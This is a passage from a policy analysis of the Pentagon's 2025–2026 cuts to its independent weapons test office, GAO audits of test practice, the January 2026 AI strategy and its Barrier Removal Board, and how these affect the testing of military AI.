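Quade said the office had kept its objectivity and independence. Quade also promised to support Hegseth's effort to speed up weapons buying, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining tests can save time without losing evidence. For example, a single drone flight can measure battery life and show whether the drone recognises vehicles. But a contractor benefits from good results, so operational testers need to check how it collected its data.

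The Pentagon's case also depends on the services keeping their own capacity to test. In their August 2026 letter, Warren and Norcross asked how the Pentagon had accounted for reductions in the services' testing. If the services' testing shrinks along with the independent office, the services will be less able to replace the lost oversight.

### Speed, savings or Golden Dome?

Hegseth gives speed as a reason for the cuts in his order, but he does not mention China or AI. The press release comes closer to describing a race, but only with a stock phrase about preserving "our decisive advantage".

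The evidence that officials wanted to cut costs is stronger. The order came with a savings estimate, and the Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review. Warren asked for the analysis behind the review and the estimate, but the Pentagon did not provide it. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found that the office had delayed weapons or simply thought it cost too much.

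Critics instead linked the cuts to Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system for the United States. Zacharias and another former official suspected that the administration wanted to field the system without tests that might embarrass it. Warren and Norcross cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome. Several missile-warning programmes that could contribute to Golden Dome left the list in August 2025. Their removal fits the suspicion but could have had other causes, and no public document so far confirms the motive.

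Hegseth explicitly linked speed and risk in November 2025, when he announced a wider reform of weapons buying. "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said, and he accepted more risk in purchasing in exchange for less risk in operations. Because the speech came almost six months after he ordered the cuts to the test office, it is weak evidence of his reasons for them. The evidence as a whole suggests that both speed and savings mattered, and that the race with China was at most a background factor.

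### Congress's response

Senators from both parties criticized the cuts. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called them "reckless and damaging". The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, was more cautious but said they would amount to "a reversal of congressional policy". At a hearing on 1 August, the nominee to lead the office dismissed senators' worries about the cuts (Liang 2025, *The INSIDER daily digest*).

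Congress responded in section 904 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to ensure that each year's budget request is "sufficient to enable the Director to fulfill the duties" that the law assigns. The request must also cover contracts with federally funded research centres such as IDA, whose support Hegseth had ended.

The duty covers only the Secretary's budget request, so Congress still has to provide the money. It also depends on what "sufficient" means. If the office needs 45 people to review 173 programmes but would need 70 to review 265, the Secretary could call either budget sufficient by choosing how many programmes to put on the list.

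In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also gave the office 60 days to report how the reorganization had affected testing. The office had not submitted the report by May 2026. In June, GAO found that the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth again on 12 August 2026, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They urged him to reverse the cuts and asked 26 questions, with answers due in two weeks. The questions included whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes to remove from the list, and how the Pentagon would ensure those programmes still got adequate testing. They also argued that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was failing to meet section 904. The audit is good evidence that the office lacked capacity, but section 904 concerns the budget request,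 so proving a breach would require evidence from the request itself.

### The missing annual reports

The letter also protested against the removal of links to reports from DOT&E's *Publications* page. The page had linked to every annual report since 2000 and to a public oversight list dated 14 May 2026. According to POGO, the office removed the links to the reports on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon described this as a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security.

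That explanation is hard to accept for reports that had been public for up to 25 years. Removing the links mainly made the reports harder for ordinary readers to find. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the Pentagon's website for anyone who knew their addresses, and it posted its own links to them.

The security argument is stronger for new reports, which could reveal weaknesses an enemy might exploit. But the law already allows a classified report alongside the unclassified one. POGO argued that a separate law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online, and that removing them therefore appeared illegal.

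The oversight list also became harder to see, because DOT&E's page, *T&E Oversight List* (2026), now links only to a version that requires a government access card. Researchers can still study the 2025 removals in POGO's archive, but they cannot use DOT&E's page to check whether an autonomous drone has joined or left the list since then.

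## Whether testing was what delayed weapons

Hegseth justified the cuts to the test office partly by arguing that some of its work slowed the fielding of weapons, but he gave no example. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 provide better evidence. The auditors mainly blamed delays on decisions officials made before testing began, but they did not measure how many months testing adds to a programme.

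Programme schedules can make testing look slower than it is. Suppose a drone's operational test takes two months and shows that nearby radar cuts off its control signal. Engineers need eight months to fix the fault, and testers need two more to repeat the test. Testing accounts for only four months of the resulting one-year delay. Without the test, troops would have received the drone a year earlier, but it would have stopped responding near radar.

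### GAO's audit of test policy

In its December 2025 audit, GAO reported that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programme offices often blame delays on problems found in testing. GAO said programmes regularly begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because tests reveal the delays these plans cause.

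The Pentagon and the Navy complained that a draft GAO audit unfairly cited testing as a cause of delay. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and that delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late. The Pentagon sent its complaint in November 2025, about six months after Hegseth cut the test office, citing speed. Some of its comments came from the research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing and had a reason to defend it. Even so, the Pentagon's formal response contradicted the argument for the cuts.

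GAO compared seven binding policies with the practices of leading companies. Four policies applied across the Pentagon and covered developmental testing, operational testing, systems engineering and digital engineering. The other three belonged to the Air Force, Army and Navy. GAO left out guidebooks, which programmes may ignore, and its list does not include the December 2024 manual on AI.

The companies' tools include digital twins and digital threads. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a product that engineers keep updating with data from the real one. A digital thread is a shared record that gives designers, testers and users the same current data.

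| Practice | What it involves | Main gap in the Pentagon-wide test policies |
|---|---|---|
| Early involvement of testers | Testers help write the acquisition strategy, the plan for buying the weapon | The developmental policy provides for this only on the software and middle-tier routes |
| Iterative testing | Teams test, fix and retest in short cycles | Required only on the software route, except for cyber testing |
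| Digital twins and threads | Testers use the designers' own digital models and data | No general requirement to use them, and no guarantee of access |
| Repeated user feedback | Users comment throughout testing under a written agreement | Called for only on the route for urgent needs, with no set process |

The engineering policies did not fill these gaps. The Air Force and Army required testers to be involved earlier than the Pentagon did, but otherwise the services' policies added little. The Army's policy dated from 2018, before the Pentagon created its current set of purchasing routes. The research and engineering office, the Air Force and the Army had drafted revisions that would move towards iterative testing or digital models.

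GAO also examined eight programmes and found no evidence that they had applied the four practices in testing. Officials from nearly half of them said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. The strategy for the T-7A, an Air Force training jet, did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. The test plans for new F-22 sensors did not cover how to use continuing feedback from pilots. The Army intended to use digital tools for its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, but not for iterative testing, and the Navy did not fully adopt iterative testing for its Ford-class aircraft carrier. The other four programmes were the F-35 fighter, an Army headset, an Army combat vehicle and a Navy landing craft.

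These programmes are not a representative sample, and GAO did not choose them for their use of AI. The audit shows that the Pentagon tests differently from companies that develop products quickly. It does not compare Pentagon programmes that tested early with similar ones that tested late, so it does not show how much time the companies' methods would save. Weapons may also benefit less than commercial products. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, point out that carmakers face a more limited problem than a military whose ships, aircraft and drones must all work together against an enemy. Douglas Schmidt (not Eric Schmidt, who chaired the AI commission) and Nickolas Guertin were the last two confirmed heads of the test office before the cuts.

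### The 13 recommendations

GAO recommended that the Pentagon and each of the three military departments involve testers in the acquisition strategy, plan iterative tests with digital twins, and write agreements for continuing user feedback. These make up 12 of its 13 recommendations. The other is for the Pentagon's purchasing office to require testers' advice in its own policies. All 13 were still open in March 2026, when GAO recorded the planned completion dates.

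| Recommendations | Addressed to | Response to the audit | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Pentagon research and engineering office and independent test office | Partly agreed | End of 2026 |
| 4–6 | Air Force | Agreed | End of 2026 |
| 7–9 | Army | Agreed | End of 2027 |
| 10–11 | Navy | Partly agreed | End of 2027 |
| 12 | Navy | Rejected | No date |
| 13 | Pentagon purchasing office | Agreed | January 2028 |

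The Pentagon accepted that testers should advise on acquisition strategies, but said a test policy has no authority over how programme offices write them. The purchasing office would have to act first. On iterative testing, it argued that acquisition strategies, not test plans, determine the minimum viable product, the first basic version worth fielding. It agreed that its policies lacked a process for gathering user feedback and wanted to coordinate one with the services. It saw no need to change its engineering policies.

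The Army accepted its three recommendations. The Air Force did too, but said its existing policy already met two of them, and GAO disagreed. The Navy wanted to wait for new Pentagon policy before revising its own. It rejected user agreements because its programmes already had to consult fleet operators when planning tests. GAO replied that this fell short of an agreement to collect feedback throughout testing. The Navy later planned to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning teams.

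Hegseth's staff cuts took effect within weeks, but the changes that could speed up testing without weakening it were due 19 to 32 months after his order. One of those changes depends on purchasing policies that were not due until January 2028, although the Pentagon planned to finish its test policies by the end of 2026.

### Why late testing costs time

A faulty part takes longer to fix once other parts of the design depend on it. Suppose the chip that runs a drone's image-recognition model overheats. Early in the design, engineers can pick another chip. Once they have settled the airframe, extra cooling adds weight, which reduces range, and the drone needs new flight tests. If the factory has already delivered 200 drones, those need rebuilding too.

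GAO's interviews show why testers often get involved late. Air Force testers depend on purchasing officials to secure the contractor's data and models in the contract, and negotiating for them sometimes took an extra year. Testers at the Air Force Test Center traditionally shared findings only after the final report was signed, so engineers started repairs later than they could have. Navy testers said many programmes put off testing while they deal with other problems, and the purchasing system gives managers no incentive to test sooner. Cutting oversight staff would not shorten any of these delays.

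Involving operational testers early can also shorten the final test. If they need 60 drone flights and can make three a week, the test takes 20 weeks. Suppose they join the programme early and arrange for 24 of the developmental flights to use ordinary troops and realistic jamming. If the data from those flights are good enough to count, the final test needs only 36 more flights and takes 12 weeks, and the testers still have evidence from 60 flights.

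Early testing has drawbacks too. A rough prototype may fail for reasons its designers already know, and retraining the recognition model later could make the 24 early flights unusable as evidence.

### Navy ships and autonomous vessels

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (January 2026), based partly on test plans for nine ship programmes, found that builders commonly deliver the first ship of a class late, which delays its operational tests. The Navy then has to choose between testing the ship and using it. Initial operational testing of the first Ford-class carrier began in August 2022 and may not end until fiscal 2027 because of the ship's deployments. The unfinished tests have not kept the carrier out of service.

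Purchases also go ahead before test results are in. The Navy plans to have more than half of its Columbia-class submarines under contract by the time it expects to finish initial operational testing of the first one. Sailors may discover a new ship's limitations only during an exercise or a deployment.

The audit found waste in testing itself. Staff travelled across the country for tests and found the equipment unprepared. Some centres shipped hard drives because they had no common network for large files. The Navy lost data and collected some of it twice. Navy testers also said they used to check ships against specifications written years earlier, even if the fleet no longer needed what they described.

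Many of these problems come from spending too little on testing. In January 2025, DOT&E reported that 21 programmes with approved test plans or strategies lacked the money to carry them out. The Navy relies on a single remotely controlled ship for missile-defence trials that would endanger a crew. That ship is nearly 50 years old and last entered a dry dock in 2012. The Navy skipped a maintenance period between 2018 and 2022 because several late programmes needed the ship for tests. Schedule pressure thus helped wear out equipment that later programmes would need. By contrast, decades of steady funding produced a computer model that allowed the Navy to cut the number of live tests it needed by at least half.

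GAO made three recommendations to the Navy. The Navy agreed to plan its investment in digital test tools, partly agreed with the recommendation to decide how to replace the test ship, and rejected the recommendation to give fleet organizations consistent representation in test planning.

Testing plays an even smaller part in GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (June 2026), the public summary of a classified report from March 2025. The Navy had worked on autonomous vessels and aircraft for decades but turned few of them into purchasing programmes. GAO blamed turnover among senior leaders, separate organizations for air, surface and undersea systems, and competition for money with traditional ships and submarines. The Navy had also finalized the requirements for its largest uncrewed surface and undersea vessels too early, which made it harder to adapt them as needs changed.

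The summary does not list testing among the causes, and it describes experiments at sea as helping to refine requirements. It leaves out classified details, and the auditors had not set out to study test policy, so the omission does not prove that testing caused no delay. But they interviewed more than 200 officials and visited the centres and squadrons most involved in developing and testing these systems, so they would probably have heard if testing had been a main obstacle.

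### Eight obstacles to military AI

The broadest study, Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Carnegie Endowment, August 2026), gives testing a larger role. It draws on interviews and on Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer. Testing is one of the eight kinds of obstacle he identifies, along with technical limits, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, integration into units, and human oversight of missions. He does not estimate how much delay each one causes, but he suggests that integration may be the hardest.

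Steckler treats testing as a real constraint, citing a RAND estimate that it accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. These cost figures do not show how long testing delayed any weapon.

Steckler's strongest example for the reformers is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 after an urgent request, and the aircraft flew a year later. It then went through six more years of development and assessments before it was ready for operations in 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft. Seven years of preparation is a lot for about five years of service. But Steckler does not separate the time spent on testing from the time spent on development, and the accidents make it hard to argue that the aircraft needed less of either.

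In his other main example, by contrast, haste early in the programme appears to have caused much of the delay that showed up in testing. The Army's THAAD missile defence system went under contract in 1992. Testing began in 1995, and the system failed tests for years. Its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control had caused the failures. The first system did not enter service until 2008.

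Two officials who had worked on the Replicator initiative told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for its disappointing results. The services insisted on their existing contracts, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. Steckler also blames limited early testing for the Switchblade's poor performance against jamming in Ukraine.

Steckler also reports a case that bears on the AI commission's claim that assurance speeds adoption. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the delay to missing doctrine and training. The case shows that doubt can slow adoption, but not that another test would have removed the doubt.

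Steckler concludes that testing should be "modernized, not eliminated". He would let users test cheap, simple systems in the field but keep closer scrutiny for complex autonomous ones. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, published by CSIS, another Washington think tank, goes further and calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

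### The reformers' best case

Test reports leave out the harm caused by delay. Troops who do not have the new weapon fight with the old one, which may be worse than a new weapon with known faults. A month of testing is worthwhile only if its findings matter more than a month of use, and for a cheap reconnaissance drone they may not. The reformers are also right that some of the time now spent on testing produces little evidence.

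Duplicated tests are the clearest example. The Department of War's November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* proposes common standards for test data so that one service can accept another's results.

Slow security approvals matter most for AI because models can be retrained often. Suppose an authorization to operate takes six months and the developer retrains the model every month. If each version needs its own approval, troops always use a model six versions behind the latest. Faster approval would help them without removing any test of whether the model works. The audits described here do not measure this delay, so the evidence for it is largely older complaints, such as those the AI commission recorded.

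Programmes also wait because test ranges are scarce. If a programme waits three months for a two-week slot, shortening the test to one week saves only a week, while opening another range could save most of the three months. The same is true of the Navy's ageing test ship. Reformers and testers agree on this, but adding test capacity costs money.

The strongest technical complaint is that the Pentagon designed its rules for hardware. Jack Shanahan, the first head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other continuously updated software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the usual scale for judging whether a technology is mature misses factors specific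 to AI. They propose an additional framework for judging AI, so rules better suited to AI might not require fewer checks.

Schmidt and Guertin concede much of this. They want smaller, earlier tests in place of huge trials followed by months of repairs, and they would let front-line units try incremental updates if the units could reverse them. But they warn that the Pentagon cut its testers before automated tools could replace them. Like the AI commission, they expect untested weapons to spread more slowly. As former heads of the office, they had a stake in its survival, but their concessions show that its defenders also wanted to change the old system.

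### What the 2025 reforms changed in testing

President Trump began the wider overhaul of weapons buying with Executive Order 14265 in April 2025. The changes to testing came in the November strategy and in a memorandum that Hegseth signed the same month. GAO had already sent its draft audit to the Pentagon, so it did not assess those changes.

Part of the strategy matches the auditors' findings. The strategy promises money and authority for the centre that manages test ranges, and more simulation, automated testing and shared data. It also calls for more integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and use the same results.

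Other parts of the strategy reduce independent scrutiny, which the audits had not identified as the source of delay. The strategy returns oversight of testing to the military departments "for most programs" and presents the cut to the test office as a first step. It promises fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more testers, but sets no number for either. It calls for technical experts to help reduce the testing needed to certify and accept weapons, and favours more self-certification by experienced suppliers.

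The strategy also gives the new portfolio acquisition executives, who each manage a group of related weapons, direct authority over testing staff. This could bring testers into decisions earlier, as GAO recommended, but it could also make them less willing to report problems, since their supervisor would be responsible for delivering the weapon on time. The law still keeps operational testing of major programmes under separate control, so the risk is greatest for developmental tests and smaller purchases.

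The strategy cites speed and redundancy as the reasons for these changes. Elsewhere it mentions delivering weapons "faster than our adversaries", but does not connect any particular change in testing to a rival's progress. The race argument may have made speed the priority, but it does not explain why officials chose to reduce oversight when the audits pointed to poor planning and underfunded test equipment.

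For updated AI, the memorandum's most important change concerns modifications to fielded systems. According to GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*, it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to write policies that allow continuous updates to these systems. Programmes could also replace components without requalifying the whole system, and modify systems within established limits. For a drone, a new battery with the same output and weight should need little testing. A new camera could need much more, even if it fits the same mount and has a higher resolution, because the recognition model was trained on images from the old one. The policies will therefore have to define an equivalent part by its effect on the model as well as by its size, weight and power.

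## The January 2026 AI strategy and the waiver board

Hegseth's 2025 reforms of weapons buying reduced oversight in the name of speed but rarely mentioned a rival. On 9 January 2026 he linked speed to rivalry in a six-page memorandum that set out a new AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum uses the word "race" five times and lists testing alongside security approvals and contracting in a passage about eliminating "blockers". It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

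### The race and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The memorandum names no rival country and describes the United States as ahead of its adversaries. In 2021 the AI commission had also argued for speed, but on the grounds that America was unprepared. The argument for speed therefore no longer depends on who is ahead, and it includes no point at which officials could slow down.

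The memorandum's most quoted claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the match between what a system does and what people want it to do, so he may have been telling officials to accept some misbehaving AI. The word could also mean agreement among departments, in which case he was telling officials not to wait for consensus.

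Under either reading, whether the claim is true depends on the system. Suppose a month's delay to a drafting tool wastes 200 hours of staff time, and an early release has a 5% chance of a fault that wastes 1,000 hours. Releasing early would waste an average of 50 hours, so the office should release the tool now. For software that proposes targets, a fault could kill civilians and a delay could leave troops exposed. Officials cannot know which risk is greater without some testing to show how often the software is wrong.

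The passage on blockers is also ambiguous. It calls for eliminating blockers to data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. A blocker to testing could be something that delays testers, such as a shortage of ranges, and removing it would help them. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that test policy is one of the obstacles. Three days later, Hegseth used a similar list in a speech at SpaceX and said "we are blowing up these barriers", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

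The memorandum tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". An official who wants to keep a test must therefore justify the delay it causes. No earlier Pentagon policy had so directly connected testing to the argument that the United States is in an AI race.

### New models within 30 days

The memorandum orders the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. It makes this a primary criterion for buying models. Read strictly, the order requires the ability to deploy quickly, so an official could still hold back a model that tested badly. But the memorandum does not name any test a model must pass first. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 repeated the one-month goal.

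Security approval alone takes longer than that. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School paper by a Navy lieutenant, found that authorizations to operate routinely take three to six months in all three services, so even a three-month authorization would miss the target by two months. Courtney suggests authorizing a platform once and then changing the models on it, much as the AI commission proposed in 2020.

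Thirty days is also short for physical trials. At ten a day, testers could complete 300, barely enough to support a claim of 99% reliability in one mix of conditions, and they would have no time left for analysis or repairs. Language models are easier to test in bulk, because a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. Writing questions with expert-checked answers and watching real users work with the model take much longer. Testers could prepare the questions and the user trials in advance and reuse them for every release, and they would have more time if companies gave them early access. The memorandum does not prohibit any of this, but it assigns no money or staff to it.

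The target also applies mainly to generative AI, which the independent test office had left out of its 2024 manual.

### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the January speech, he said the term now means "objectively truthful" AI that troops use securely and within the law. He also said the days of "equitable AI" were gone, rejecting by name one of the five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

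The memorandum bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It gives the CDAO 90 days to create objectivity benchmarks, which become another primary criterion for buying models. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that a company's usage policy cannot rule out a lawful military application.

Truthfulness overlaps with reliability for a chatbot that answers questions, but much less for other military AI. A drone's vehicle recogniser has no ideological views to test, and a benchmark for objectivity would not show whether it fails in snow. The law does not ensure reliability either, because software can be lawful to use and still work badly.

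The memorandum does not repeal the five principles or mention Directive 3000.09, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The reliability principle, which requires testing, therefore formally remained in place but was open to revision.

### What the board can and cannot waive

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, was to set up the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly. It has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements" and can send other obstacles to more senior officials. The memorandum does not list its members, set criteria for waivers, limit how long they last, or require the board to publish them. It does not mention the independent test office.

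Michael already oversaw developmental testing, and the CDAO had moved under the same office in 2025. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* notes that a companion memorandum also placed the centre that manages test ranges among the organizations Michael leads. One official could therefore waive a test or find the range time for it. This might speed up testing, but it also gives the official responsible for fast adoption influence over the test evidence.

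The board's power depends on the legal source of each requirement.

| Requirement | Beyond the board's power | Probably within it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | Tests that the law requires before a major programme enters full production | Tests that only policy requires, including many for software and middle-tier products |
| Live-fire testing | Survivability and lethality tests required by law | Extra tests against cyber attack, corrupted data and deceptive inputs |
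| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The law of war | Unclear, because the directive has its own waiver procedure |
| Security authorization | The general duty to secure federal systems | Many of the steps, forms and repeat reviews |
| CDAO test guidance | Nothing | Little to waive, since most of it is advice and tools |

The law protects operational testing much more strongly for large weapons than for AI software. The board cannot send a new fighter into full production without its operational test, but it could probably excuse a targeting application from the test that policy requires before software enters service. Under the 2024 AI manual, however, programmes on the oversight list need the Director's approval to depart from the manual's procedures. The memorandum does not settle whether the board could overrule the Director.

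Live-fire testing has the firmest protection because, by law, only the Secretary of Defense can waive it. But the policy that extends this testing to data poisoning and other attacks on AI does not have that protection.

Senior review is the requirement for which it is hardest to tell whether the board can grant a waiver. Directive 3000.09 is policy, so a power to waive non-statutory requirements would seem to cover it. But the directive reserves waivers of senior review for the Deputy Secretary, in cases of urgent military need. Lawyers usually expect an explicit change before a general rule displaces a specific one, and the memorandum contains none. However, Hegseth signed the memorandum and outranks the Deputy Secretary. The safest course would be for the board to refer such a request to the Deputy Secretary, as the memorandum allows. Michael has also said that the military is developing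 procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*).

The board has the most freedom to waive requirements for security authorizations, and the memorandum encourages offices to accept each other's authorizations. But not all of these rules loosened. ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon's new cyber testing manual requires cyber validation before operational reviews and that the results are used in authorization decisions. The board could also waive parts of that manual, because it is policy.

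The CDAO's test frameworks and toolkit need no waiver. The office can rewrite them itself, and a project team can often simply ignore them.

Congress has created new duties that the board cannot waive. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a team that assesses AI models across the department, and to write standards for their performance and testing. According to Courtney, the team was due by June 2026 and its framework by June 2027. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had not yet set up the team.

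No waiver by the board appears to be on the public record. The board may have granted none or settled disputes informally, or the Pentagon may have kept its decisions private. DOT&E's annual report must assess waivers of test requirements, but the latest one covers the year that ended in September 2025, before the board existed.

### A baseline or a negotiable exception

The main legal criticism of the memorandum is that it lets programmes negotiate oversight requirements that every programme once had to meet. The "any lawful use" clause shifts responsibility for managing risk from companies to the government. Contracting officers must also judge a model's objectivity without an established method. Critics see a danger in expanding the power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that would have to make these judgements and that knows which rules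 matter.

The criticism somewhat overstates how firm the old requirements were. Directive 3000.09 has had a waiver clause since 2012, and managers of smaller programmes already had a lot of freedom in testing. The larger change is that a programme that wants an exception can now appeal to a board whose purpose is to remove barriers. Previously, it usually had to persuade the office that owned the rule and knew why it existed. The board could weaken testers even if it never issues a waiver, because a tester who expects to lose an appeal may agree to a smaller test.

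The reformers have a strong case on security approvals. In Defense One's *Pentagon’s innovation arm looks beyond acquisition reform to speed commercial tech buying* (2025), Liz Young McNally of the Defense Innovation Unit called the authorization process "a tremendous barrier" because of the time and cost involved. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, had identified 13 internal barriers to innovation across security, purchasing, information technology and staffing. Both complaints predate Hegseth's memorandum.

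Even critics of the strategy accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the barriers removed since early 2025 "long overdue for removal", even though Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They report that a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and they cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which none reported authorization times under six months. Offices that claimed to accept each other's approvals often still repeated the whole review.

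Duplication also affects performance tests. Courtney gives the example of an AI model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Requiring them to start from the existing results and test what differs, such as salt air, could save time with little downside.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* rejects the choice between speed and responsible use as a "false dichotomy". This is true of paperwork that adds no evidence. But the reformers' best examples concern repeated security reviews, and the reformers do not identify a performance test that the Pentagon could safely drop. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security approval the default for models that change often, but still require an independent performance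 check however fast security approval becomes.

Courtney mainly objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. He proposes three standing tracks instead. Office chatbots would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Tools such as intelligence aids would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's results. Autonomous weapons and targeting software would have to follow the full 2024 manual. This would let simple software move faster, without anyone having to decide under pressure which tests to waive.

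### The seven lead projects

Seven "pace-setting projects" were meant to prove the strategy worked. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to help manage battles. Ender's Foundry is meant to speed up simulation, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years". Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models, and Enterprise Agents builds agents for office work.

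The memorandum requires monthly reports on how quickly each project deploys and updates its AI. The CDAO also measures use and "mission impact", and these measures will largely decide future funding. None of the required measures is explicitly an error rate, although a good measure of mission impact might capture errors. Hegseth also ordered a review of funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Project leaders therefore have a stronger financial reason to get AI into use than to find out how often it fails.

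One project, Ender's Foundry, could help testers directly. It is meant to speed up testing as well as simulation, according to *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Federal News Network's interview with Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy chief.

The projects had until 9 July 2026 to demonstrate their work to users. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that deadline and by mid-August had not said where the projects stood. In June, however, the CDAO had chosen 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event called Crucible 2 (Jamison 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). It is unclear whether the Pentagon counted that event as a demonstration.

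GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In his January speech, Hegseth promised that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the platform that month. Grok arrived on 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a new supplier is harder than updating an existing supplier's model, but a seven-month delay suggests that the 30-day target was far from normal practice.

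No public evidence shows that testing caused these delays. Kane and Chaudhry blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and means of evaluation, along with slow security approvals. The board can help with the approvals, but it cannot fix the shortage of engineers by granting waivers.

### From one vendor to eight

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This followed a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its Claude model out of fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Stone of Reuters had quoted Michael in March as saying that restrictions in existing AI contracts threatened to paralyse missions in progress. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals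 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Using more suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company and lets testers compare rival models, but it also adds to the testers' work. If each company released a major model every three months, one supplier would produce four models a year and eight would produce 32. With eight, a new model would arrive about every 11 days, so testers would have two or three inside the 30-day window at any time.

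Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had not expanded its means of evaluation to match. It relied heavily on benchmarks supplied by the companies, which have an interest in good scores. The CDAO's Responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The office started work on clearer test procedures that spring but then lost staff.

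A company's usage limits are a poor substitute for government testing, and Michael reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems with leaving these decisions to private firms. But a limit can reflect what the developer knows about where its model is unreliable, and a buyer that removes the limit needs to find out for itself where those weaknesses are.

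### The Air Force's version

The Department of the Air Force (2026), which includes the Space Force, cleared its own AI strategy for publication in April. Its foreword links the need for speed to adversaries' heavy investment in AI. The strategy tells testers to work "at the speed of war" and produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" instead of an exhaustive checklist.

The strategy includes some sound test practice. It calls for continuous evaluation of capability, safety and resistance to cyber attack, with more assurance for riskier missions. But it does not define what counts as sufficient evidence. It also describes the tester's job partly as "relentlessly pushing capabilities" to troops, which may make it hard for testers to recommend against fielding a system.

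The strategy also changes the purpose of the service's data and AI board from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". Staff who cannot remove an obstacle can take it to this board and then to the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. The service promises to meet all its legal obligations and to challenge other requirements that do not directly benefit troops. Its examples of legal obligations include privacy and information security laws, but not the laws on operational and live-fire testing. The list is not exhaustive, so the testing laws still apply, but a project leader who relied on it could overlook them.

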